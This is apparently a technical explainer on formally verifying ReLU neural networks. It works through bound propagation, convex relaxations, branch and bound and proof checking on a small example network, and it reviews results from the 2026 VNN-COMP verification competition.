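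SoundnessBench contains false properties whose counterexamples are hard for standard attacks to find, so a verifier that declares one of them proved is wrong. SAT ReLU translates 100 logical formulas into networks, each with an extra output that rules out every input value between 0 and 1. Half of the formulas can be made true by some choice of yes-or-no values, and the correct answer for each formula is known in advance.

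In the 2026 main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the verifier NeuralSAT, which solved 2,637 problems, and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164. SuperSimple had 14 such results, although its method is sound.

These counts combine false proofs with violations that a tool reported but could not support, so NeuralSAT's 94 are not necessarily all false proofs. A new tool, Agate, had 955, and its developer found a last-minute bug that had produced invalid counterexamples. The counts may also miss some false proofs. The organizers usually don't know the right answer, so they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

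### The new rule for counterexamples

The competition awarded 10 points for a correct verdict and deducted 150 for an incorrect one, so the organizers needed a reliable way to settle disagreements. They required any tool that reported a violation to prove it with a counterexample.

In earlier years, the rules allowed counterexamples to miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance, to account for rounding. As a result, one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the rules could treat both as correct. Suppose a specification lets an input value go up to 0.5, and the network first makes a mistake at 0.50005. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, 0.50005 would count as a valid counterexample.

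Under the 2026 rule, the organizers check a counterexample as follows:

1. The input must meet the specification's input conditions exactly, with no tolerance.
2. The organizers run the network on that input with fixed versions of the software, on a CPU.
3. If the resulting output meets the query's conditions exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrules any tool that claimed a proof.
4. If the output misses those conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but its counterexample cannot overrule anyone else's proof.

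Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The organizers' run also involves rounding, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid on one computer but not on another. A counterexample that exists only because of rounding could even override a proof that is correct for real numbers. For security this is the right outcome, because an attacker faces the network as a computer actually runs it.

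### Proofs that a small program can check

Disagreements between tools reveal only some errors. A more direct safeguard is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. Isac and colleagues added this ability to the Marabou verifier.

Their small network shows what such a proof contains. A counterexample would need an output between 0.25 and 0.5. Marabou splits the problem according to whether each ReLU passes its input on or returns 0:

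- If h₁ is 0, then b₁ can be at most 0. But b₁ = x₁ − x₂ is at least 1.
- If h₁ equals b₁ and h₂ is 0, the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
- If h₁ equals b₁ and h₂ equals b₂, then b₂ must be at least 0. But b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most −4 + 2 = −2.

Every case ends in a contradiction, so no counterexample exists. The proof file lists the cases and, where a contradiction takes some algebra, says which multiples of the network's equations to add together. In the last case the checker adds −2 times the equation x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0, the equation −2h₁ − b₂ = 0, and −2 times the equation b₁ − h₁ = 0. The result is

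−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0.

The left side can never exceed −2, so the equation can't hold. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multiples exist whenever a set of linear conditions is contradictory. The verifier has to find these multiples, and the checker only has to multiply, add and compare.

Isac and colleagues tested this on 113 ACAS Xu properties that Marabou had reported as proved. Recording the proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average. The proofs contained more than 1.46 million cases, and the checker rejected 77 of them, probably because of rounding. It accepted every case for 97 of the 113 properties. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic then confirmed the 77 rejected cases in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou's verdicts were right even though some of its recorded proofs contained errors.

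*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) presents a proof format that different verifiers can share. Each proof records only which ReLUs are on or off in each case. The checker rebuilds the equations from the network file and uses Gurobi, a commercial solver, to confirm that each case is impossible. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. On 400 true properties, it confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs that different versions of those two verifiers produced. On 54 problems that Marabou had solved, its longest check took 38 seconds, compared with 785 seconds for Marabou's own checker.

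Proofs can still be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* reports that removing unnecessary facts makes the proofs 37% to 82% smaller. But Isac and colleagues point out that no known method guarantees a short proof for every true property, and that finding one would settle a major open question in theoretical computer science. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, although its organizers have made requiring them a long-term goal.

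### What still has to be trusted

Proof checking reduces the trusted base, the parts that must be correct for a security claim to hold. An 800-line checker can realistically meet Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be small enough to analyze completely. A mistake in α,β-CROWN can't produce a false guarantee unless the checker also accepts the faulty proof. This matters more as AI begins to write verifiers. The coding agent Claude Code wrote most of Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, over two months. The organizers counted no incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Vibecheck, but checkable proofs would be better evidence that its results are correct.

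The checkers have dependencies of their own. Duong and colleagues assume that the Gurobi solver is correct, and suggest using several solvers to guard against errors. Marabou's checker does not need an outside solver for its routine work, but it uses rounded arithmetic, and Marabou simplifies each problem before it begins recording the proof. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a slower version of that checker, written in a language that allows exact arithmetic and a formal proof that the checker is sound.

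No checker can detect a specification that fails to express what its author meant, or inputs that someone encoded incorrectly. The network file must also match the network in the product. Engineers still convert networks to ONNX largely by hand, and nobody verifies the conversion, so a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one an attacker will face.

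## Bounding what a network can output

Most verifiers begin by computing limits that a network's outputs cannot exceed. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes this as running the network on an infinite set of inputs instead of a single one. The usual technique, bound propagation, computes the limits layer by layer.

The following network is small enough to bound by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

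s = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = max(0, s), h₂ = max(0, s − 1), y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.4.

Suppose that y is the correct label's score minus another label's score, so the verifier has to prove that y > 0. If s is at most 0, both ReLUs return 0 and y is 0.4. As s rises from 0 to 1, y rises from 0.4 to 1.4. Above 1, the two ReLUs grow at the same rate and y stays at 1.4. The true minimum of y is therefore 0.4, so the property holds. Checking every case this way would take too long for a network with thousands of ReLUs, so verifiers start with faster methods.

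### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method stores a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every value in the network. To find the smallest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limit wherever the weight is positive and the upper limit wherever the weight is negative. For a whole layer with weights W and constants b, the new limits are

lower: W⁺l + W⁻u + b, upper: W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

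where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A ReLU then turns any negative limit into 0.

In the small network, s lies between −2 and 2, and s − 1 between −3 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1. These intervals put y between 0 − 1 + 0.4 = −0.6 and 2 − 0 + 0.4 = 2.4. The lower limit is correct, since y never falls below −0.6, but it doesn't prove that y is positive.

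The limit is too low because it combines two values that never occur together. For h₁ to be 0, s must be at most 0, but for h₂ to be 1, s must be 2. The intervals for h₁ and h₂ are exact. The error comes from the last step, which treats h₁ and h₂ as independent although both depend on s.

The same thing can happen without a ReLU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the example of adding x₁ + x₂ to x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4.

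Such errors can grow quickly with depth. In one experiment on digit classifiers, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the more precise limits inside the networks with interval limits. This moved the final limits by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

A more precise method writes the limits on each value as linear functions of earlier values, so the final calculation still accounts for shared inputs. Two well-known versions are CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), and DeepPoly, from *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019).

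Suppose that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU always returns z, and if u is at most 0, it always returns 0. Neither case needs an approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable: its graph bends at 0, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines,

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the bend and stays on or below the graph for any slope α from 0 to 1. It matches the ReLU exactly for negative z when α is 0 and for positive z when α is 1.

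The calculation runs backwards from the output. In the formula for y, h₁ has a positive sign, so a lower limit on y requires a lower limit on h₁, which is αs. The sign of h₂ is negative, so the verifier needs an upper limit on h₂. Its input s − 1 lies between −3 and 1, and the upper line is therefore (s + 2)/4. Together these give

y ≥ αs − (s + 2)/4 + 0.4 = (α − 1/4)s − 0.1.

Since s lies between −2 and 2, the smallest value of the right-hand side is

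−0.1 − 2|α − 1/4|.

This method improves on intervals because it adds up the effects of h₁ and h₂ on the coefficient of s before finding the worst-case value of s.

In a deeper network, the verifier continues in this way until it has a linear function of the inputs. It also needs l and u for every ReLU, which it gets by treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output and running the same backward calculation.

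The approach also works for some input changes, such as rotation, that distance limits describe poorly. Singh and colleagues report that DeepPoly gave the first proofs of robustness to image rotations that use interpolation between neighbouring pixels.

### Choosing the slopes

Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a correct limit on y, but some limits are much more useful than others:

| α | Lower limit on y as a function of s | Where it is smallest | Resulting limit |
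|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −s/4 − 0.1 | s = 2 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 3s/4 − 0.1 | s = −2 | −1.6 |
| 1/4 | −0.1 | everywhere | −0.1 |

A slope of 0 does no better than interval arithmetic, and a slope of 1 does worse. With a slope of 1/4, the two multiples of s cancel and the limit rises to −0.1.

The original CROWN picks a slope of α = 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and α = 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because it minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU's graph. For h₁, u and |l| are both 2, so the rule picks α = 1, which gives the worst limit in the table. Every slope gives the same area here, because a slope of α leaves an area of 2α to the left of the bend and 2(1 − α) to the right, which adds up to 2.

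*Fastened CROWN* (2019) points out that, for a neuron considered alone, all lower lines through the bend with slopes from 0 to 1 are equally good, because no valid lower line lies above any of them throughout the interval. It also found that tighter lines at individual neurons sometimes give looser limits at the output. The best slope depends on the rest of the network. In the example, it is 1/4 because the upper line for h₂ has that slope.

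*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced an automatic search for the best slopes, now known as α-CROWN. The search uses a gradient, as training does, but adjusts the slopes and keeps the network's weights fixed. If it starts at α = 1 in the small network, three steps of 0.25 raise the limit from −1.6 to −1.1, −0.6 and then −0.1. The search can stop at any point because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct limit.

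In deeper networks, the slopes in early layers affect l and u for later ReLUs, so finding better slopes also brings the later pairs of lines closer together.

But no slope gives the small network a lower bound above −0.1, so α-CROWN would have to return "unknown" for a property that holds with a margin of 0.4.

### Zonotopes

Another way to keep track of shared inputs is to describe the possible values as a zonotope. This is the set of all points

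c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ,

where c is a fixed centre, the g's are fixed directions called generators, and each e can be any number from −1 to 1. Several values in a network can use the same e, which records how they vary together.

In the small network, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so s = e₁ + e₂. Zonotopes represent weighted sums exactly, but each unstable ReLU requires an approximation and one new variable. The usual approximation encloses the graph between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). The new variable covers the space between them:

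h₁ = s/2 + 0.5 + 0.5e₃, h₂ = s/4 + 0.125 + 0.375e₄.

Substituting these into the formula for y gives

y = 0.775 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.5e₃ − 0.375e₄.

The absolute values of the last four coefficients add up to 1.375, so y lies between −0.6 and 2.15. Interval arithmetic gives the same lower limit but a looser upper limit of 2.4.

Salman, Yang and colleagues explain in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that this approximation is a special case of the two-line method, in which the lower line has the same slope as the upper one. For h₁ that means α = 1/2, and the earlier formula also gives −0.6. The verifier DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), uses such zonotopes and accounts for the computer's rounding.

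CROWN can use lines that aren't parallel, which can help noticeably. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues increased the average change per pixel value that they could prove harmless by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. But if brightness runs from 0 to 1, even the larger figure is less than half of one 1/255 step, far below the usual limit of 8 steps.

### Proving global robustness with two copies

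Zonotopes are especially useful for proving global robustness, which requires comparing two runs of a network. Athavale and colleagues built TwoSafe to do this. It follows two copies of the same network and computes a third zonotope for the difference between them at each layer.

The small network shows why the third zonotope matters. Suppose each input can differ by up to 0.1 between the copies. A verifier that bounds each copy separately finds that both outputs lie between −0.6 and 2.15, so they can differ by at most 2.75. Tracking the difference directly gives a much tighter bound. The two values of s differ by at most 0.2, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so h₁ and h₂ each differ by at most 0.2 between the copies. The outputs therefore differ by at most 0.4, compared with a true maximum of 0.2.

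The two inputs need to vary together over the whole input range and also separately by a small amount. For an input between 0 and 1 that may change by up to 0.1, TwoSafe writes the two versions as

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂, x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃.

Each version can take any value from 0 to 1, and their difference, 0.05(e₂ − e₃), is never more than 0.1. Athavale and colleagues used a proof assistant to confirm that this encoding covers every allowed pair and no others. A simpler encoding that used the same variables for both versions would make them always equal, so the proof would miss every attack. Using completely separate variables is also simpler, but it loosens the bounds.

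TwoSafe then checks, for each pair of different labels, whether one copy could choose the first label and the other the second, both with more than 90% confidence. Confidence that high requires the top score to lead every other score by more than ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so the tool can express the check as a set of linear conditions. If it can't rule out a pair, it splits the zonotope in two and repeats the check on each half.

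The previous tool for this task handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe's largest test was a network with 500 ReLUs that recognizes activities such as walking from 561 sensor measurements, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. TwoSafe proved in 1.4 seconds that, for any input in this range, changing every measurement by up to 0.001 does not alter a label given with more than 60% confidence.

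When measurements could change by a larger amount, up to 0.01, TwoSafe could prove the same kind of property only at 99% confidence. Under the weaker definition of robustness, which ignores a changed label unless the network is confident about both inputs, TwoSafe proved the property at 90% but found a counterexample at 60%.

The difficulty of verification depends on more than a network's size. An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs took nearly two hours to verify at 70% confidence and changes of 0.001, even though the proof covered only part of its input range. The larger network was probably easier partly because its developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which helps verification. Both networks are far smaller than typical image classifiers.

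### Cost and tightness

The methods give the following limits for the small network. The barrier described below concerns the last method in the table, a linear program.

| Method | Limits on y | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.6 to 2.4 | Similar to a few runs of the network |
| Zonotope | −0.6 to 2.15 | Grows with the number of inputs and unstable ReLUs |
| CROWN with its original slopes | −1.6 to 2.4 | A backward calculation for each neuron |
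| α-CROWN | −0.1 to 1.9 | Many repetitions of CROWN's calculation |
| Linear program | −0.1 to 1.9 | A separate optimization problem for each limit |
| True range | 0.4 to 1.4 | |

We can't rank the methods from one example. CROWN's original slopes give loose bounds here, but on most networks its bounds are much tighter than those from interval arithmetic because CROWN keeps them as functions of the original inputs.

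Zhang and colleagues calculate that CROWN needs on the order of m²n³ operations for m layers of n neurons each. For 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, that is about 10¹¹, compared with 10⁷ for running the network once. This is still practical, since in 2018 they could process a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Xu and colleagues moved the calculation to GPUs, where it can run 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program, even when it includes the search for slopes.

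Memory is now a common constraint. In one test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, bounding a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons needed almost 27 gigabytes on one GPU. Splitting the calculation between two GPUs halved this, but in deeper networks their implementation had to use interval arithmetic for some of the intermediate bounds, which caused the large errors described earlier. Splitting only the storage of the weights reproduced the single-GPU bounds exactly and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on networks with wide layers.

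### The convex relaxation barrier

The two-line method can use only one lower line for each ReLU, but h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ s both always hold. Using both limits with the upper line encloses the ReLU's graph in a triangle. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Replacing an exact condition with a larger convex region is called a convex relaxation.

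With a triangle for each ReLU, finding the lowest possible y becomes a linear program, which means minimizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. Standard software can solve it exactly. For the small network, the answer is again −0.1, at s = 0, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5. No input produces these values, because the network computes h₂ = 0 when s = 0. The linear program still allows them, since each ReLU's values lie within its triangle.

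Salman and colleagues showed that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers. Interval arithmetic, zonotopes of the kind above, CROWN and DeepPoly all replace each ReLU separately with a region at least as large as its triangle, so none of them can do better than the linear program. α-CROWN also treats each ReLU separately. It can match a linear program built from the same l and u, and can beat one whose l and u came from a cruder method. Salman and colleagues also proved that verifiers that solve the dual problem, a standard reformulation of the same optimization, have the same limit.

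To test whether the barrier matters in practice, they then solved linear programs to compute limits on the value of every neuron in a range of networks, using a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives results for two MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, when each pixel may change by up to 0.1 of the brightness range. The first three rows show certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust.

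| Method | Network trained against attacks | Network trained to be verifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Fast single-neuron method | 28.7% | 81.7% |
| Best single-neuron limits | 38.4% | 82.8% |
| Exact solver, up to an hour per problem | 65.6% | 85.6% |
| Still correct under a strong attack | 84.1% | 86.6% |

For the network trained against attacks, the best possible single-neuron bounds raised the share of images proved robust by only about 10 percentage points over the fast method. The exact solver proved many more images robust, which means that much of the shortfall came from the relaxation rather than from real adversarial examples. The looseness of the relaxation mattered far less for the other network, because its training had favoured weights for which these bounds are tight.

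### Getting past the barrier

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) tightens the limits by using all the values that feed into a ReLU, instead of only their weighted sum. Its fast algorithm outperforms the best possible method within the barrier. In the small network, this approach replaces the condition h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/4 with a stronger pair, h₂ ≤ (x₁ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ + 1)/2. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the old condition allows h₂ to be 0.5, while the new ones force it to be 0. But when both inputs are 0, the new conditions also allow 0.5, so the lower limit on y remains −0.1.

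The two ReLUs are related: h₂ can never exceed h₁, because s − 1 is always less than s. Adding h₂ ≤ h₁ to the linear program gives y ≥ 0.4, the true minimum. Relaxations that include such conditions are called multi-neuron relaxations. They take more computation to solve, and a verifier has to choose which neurons to group, since even a layer of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) studies which functions a ReLU network can compute while convex relaxations still give exact bounds on its output. It shows that multi-neuron relaxations can give exact bounds for any continuous piecewise-linear function of one variable, using a network with a single ReLU layer. But single-neuron relaxations can't give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers.

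Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) work through this example in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, using the formula x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) with inputs between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 1. The triangle relaxation gives max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so its upper bound on the whole expression is 1.5. A relaxation that also takes account of x₂ can use max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which lowers the bound to exactly 1.

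However, Mao and colleagues proved that multi-neuron relaxations can't always give exact bounds either. In their counterexample, the first layer produces two values, (u₁, u₂), which equal (2, 0) for some inputs and (0, 2) for others, but never (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. Any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), where the network would output 0. A verifier that passes convex regions from one layer to the next therefore can't prove a lower bound above 0, even if it considers every neuron in a layer together. Larger weights in the last layer can make this error arbitrarily large.

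Analyzing several layers together doesn't remove the problem unless the verifier covers the whole network at once. For any smaller fixed fraction of the layers, Mao and colleagues can separate the two parts of the counterexample by inserting enough layers that leave their inputs unchanged. They checked all their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

They conclude that a complete verifier can't rely on relaxations alone and should use them inside a method that splits the problem into cases. Most such verifiers still bound each ReLU separately, so they would start from a lower limit of −0.1 for the small network.

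## Exact verification and how far it reaches

Single-neuron bounds on the small network stopped at −0.1, too low to prove that y is positive. That network computes

s = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = max(0, s), h₂ = max(0, s − 1), y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.4,

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Splitting the problem into two cases settles it:

- If s is at most 1, h₂ is 0. Then y = h₁ + 0.4, which is at least 0.4 because a ReLU never returns a negative number.
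- If s is more than 1, both ReLUs return their inputs unchanged, so y = s − (s − 1) + 0.4 = 1.4.

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y is always positive.

### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers automate this reasoning with branch and bound. They keep a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole problem, and repeat three steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower limit on y by bound propagation. If the limit is positive, close the case.
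2. Otherwise, run the network on some inputs from that case. If y is zero or negative for one of them, that input is a counterexample and the property is false.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU, split the case according to whether the ReLU's input is positive, and add both halves to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds. The procedure always ends, because once a case fixes the state of every ReLU, the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs and a linear program can find the exact minimum.

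Branch and bound may take far too long, because a network with k unstable ReLUs can have up to 2^k cases, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. It is practical only when the bounds settle most cases after a few splits. Each split does tend to make the rest of the problem easier. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that if one set of intervals lies inside another, every ReLU that is unstable on the inner set is also unstable on the outer one. Narrowing the intervals can therefore make ReLUs stable but never unstable.

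A verifier can also split the input ranges. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks that advise aircraft. Halving the range of each of their five inputs gives 32 smaller problems. Doing the same to the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would give 2^3072 problems, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split on ReLUs instead.

### Using a split to tighten the bounds

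Suppose the verifier splits on h₁ instead of h₂. If s is negative, both ReLUs return 0 and y is 0.4. If s is at least 0, then h₁ = s, and s − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line for h₂ is s/2. This gives

y ≥ s − s/2 + 0.4 = s/2 + 0.4.

Since s is at least 0 in this case, y is at least 0.4. But plain CROWN minimizes over the original input ranges, where s can be −2, and returns −0.6. Adding the condition s ≥ 0 to a linear program would solve this, but running a linear program for every case is slow.

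β-CROWN, the method behind the second half of α,β-CROWN's name, puts the condition into the formula. Because s is at least 0, subtracting βs can only lower the right-hand side, for any β that isn't negative. The limit therefore remains correct:

y ≥ (1/2 − β)s + 0.4.

With β = 1/2, the limit is 0.4 for every s, including values outside the case. The verifier searches for good values of β the same way it searches for good slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that this turns the work into large matrix multiplications, so a GPU can bound thousands of cases at once. They also found that in this mode the slopes take more memory than the network's weights.

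In Kaulen and colleagues, the developers of α,β-CROWN describe a newer addition that discards parts of a case that can't contain a counterexample. In the small network, a slope of 0 gives y ≥ −s/4 − 0.1, so y can be zero or negative only if s is at least −0.4. A slope of 1 gives y ≥ 3s/4 − 0.1, so s must also be at most 0.14. Within that range s − 1 is always negative, so h₂ is 0 and y is at least 0.4. Together, the two bounds prove the property without any split, though neither does alone. The developers report that the technique cut total running time by more than half on one group of control problems.

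### Integer programs and clause learning

Instead of managing the cases itself, a verifier can hand the whole network to a solver for mixed-integer programs. These are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable d, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. If z lies between l and u, four linear conditions describe h = max(0, z) exactly:

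h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ud, h ≤ z − l(1 − d).

When d is 1, the second and fourth conditions force h to equal z. When d is 0, the first and third force h to be 0.

If d could be any number from 0 to 1, the same conditions would describe the triangle from the previous section. The false minimum of −0.1 had s = 0 and h₂ = 0.5, which requires d = 0.5. But a ReLU is either on or off, so the solver tries d = 0 and d = 1 separately, which is branch and bound again. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses integer programs for smaller networks, after α-CROWN has computed tight values of l and u. Tighter values shrink the triangle, so the solver has fewer false minima to rule out.

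NeuralSAT uses a technique from programs that solve logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of ReLU states can't lead to a counterexample, it records a rule, called a clause, that excludes the combination from the rest of the search. In the small network, h₂ can't be on while h₁ is off, because s would have to be both above 1 and below 0, so the clause is "h₁ is on or h₂ is off". Once the search switches h₁ off, NeuralSAT can use this clause to switch h₂ off without computing new bounds.

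The saving is trivial with two ReLUs but can be large in a bigger network. If 20 other ReLUs were also unstable, the same impossible pair could appear in up to 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. α,β-CROWN similarly turns facts learned in one part of the search into linear conditions that tighten the bounds elsewhere.

Solvers that combine logical search with arithmetic in this way are called SMT solvers, for "satisfiability modulo theories". Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early SMT solver for neural networks, in 2017. It adapted the standard algorithm for linear programs to repair violated ReLU conditions one at a time, and split a ReLU into cases only when repairs kept failing.

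Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, with running times that ranged from seconds to days and some runs that never finished. Researchers now check four of the ten ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the property in 139 cases and refuting it in 47. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 problems.

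### Why no method is fast on every network

The Reluplex paper also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. For problems in this class, anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known algorithm finds solutions quickly in every case. The proof translates logical formulas into networks, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also be used to solve every formula quickly.

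Take the clause "a or b or not c", where each variable is 1 for true and 0 for false. It is false only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. The ReLU

max(0, c − a − b)

returns 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. In general, the ReLU for a clause receives 1 minus the number of its parts that are true. A formula requires all its clauses to be true, so the network's first output is

y₁ = 1 − (sum of the clause ReLUs),

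which equals 1 when every clause is true and is 0 or less otherwise.

However, the network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every variable is 0.5, each three-part clause ReLU receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and returns 0, so every formula appears to be true. A second output, y₂, can exclude such inputs. For each variable x, it adds

max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1),

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

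Bound propagation can't enforce the second condition. For x between 0 and 1, the linear upper bound on max(0, 2x − 1) is x, so the lower bound on x − max(0, 2x − 1) is x − x = 0 for every x, and the verifier can't exclude x = 0.5. Splitting on this ReLU leaves x = 0 in one half and x = 1 in the other, which amounts to trying "false" and then "true". With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations.

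NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many instances are easier. The SAT ReLU benchmark has networks of this form with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers settled all 100 of its problems, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per problem. Another verifier, PyRAT, found a solution for all 50 formulas that have one, but proved only 39 of the other 50 unsatisfiable.

The way a network is written also affects the difficulty. Any value z can be rewritten as

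z = c + max(0, z − c) − max(0, c − z).

This leaves the result unchanged but adds two ReLUs that are unstable whenever c lies inside z's range. The tool ReluSplitter similarly makes stable ReLUs unstable without changing what the network computes. On a 120-problem benchmark that used ReluSplitter, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved every problem, NeuralSAT solved 108, and PyRAT solved 94.

### The 2026 competition

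The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks and involved 467 networks. The organizers ran every tool themselves on rented computers. Teams could choose between machines of equal cost, such as one with 64 processor cores and no GPU or one with 32 cores and a GPU. The people who proposed a benchmark set the time limit for each of its problems, and the rules capped each benchmark's total at six hours.

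A tool earned no points for a timeout but lost points for an incorrect result. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points received a score of 100, and the others were scored in proportion to their points. The highest possible total was therefore 2,400, and a benchmark with 12 problems counted as much as one with 1,080.

| Verifier | Score | Problems settled | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
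| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. The surprise was Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code. It combines most of the methods described so far, including zonotopes, optimized slopes, integer programs and branch and bound on a GPU. It settled 92% of the problems, against 94% for α,β-CROWN. The same university's earlier verifier, nnenum, won the 2020 competition but came eleventh in 2026. A small team with an AI agent can now come close to a verifier that several universities have developed over years, at least on published benchmarks with known methods to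 draw on.

More than half of the gap between the top two scores came from one traffic-sign benchmark. α,β-CROWN received the maximum score of 100 there for finding counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, each showing that a classifier's answer could be changed. Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the properties.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, settled 46% of the problems without any case splitting, mostly by finding counterexamples. The stronger tools' advantage is in proofs: α,β-CROWN proved more than three times as many properties as SuperSimple.

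### What the scores hide

A total score combines very different kinds of problem. The following benchmarks vary widely in network size, how many inputs can change, and how much they can change.

| Benchmark | Weights and constants | Inputs that vary | What each problem covers | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | A box around the rewordings of one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
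| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | A whole type of aircraft encounter | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of 1/255 to every value in one image | 123 of 200 |
| Generated road scenes | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Small ranges of distance and surroundings | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Among these benchmarks, the vision transformers were the hardest for α,β-CROWN, even though they are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16.

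The VGG-16 result is impressive in that it covers a well-known image classifier at its original size. But in some of its 18 problems, the attacker can change only one pixel. When few inputs vary, most ReLUs in the early layers stay in one state, so the problem is much smaller than the network's size suggests. A proof for such a problem does not cover an attacker who can change the whole image.

Another benchmark, MetaRoom, concerns a robot's camera moving slightly inside a building. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree, much smaller than the movements involved in installing a camera.

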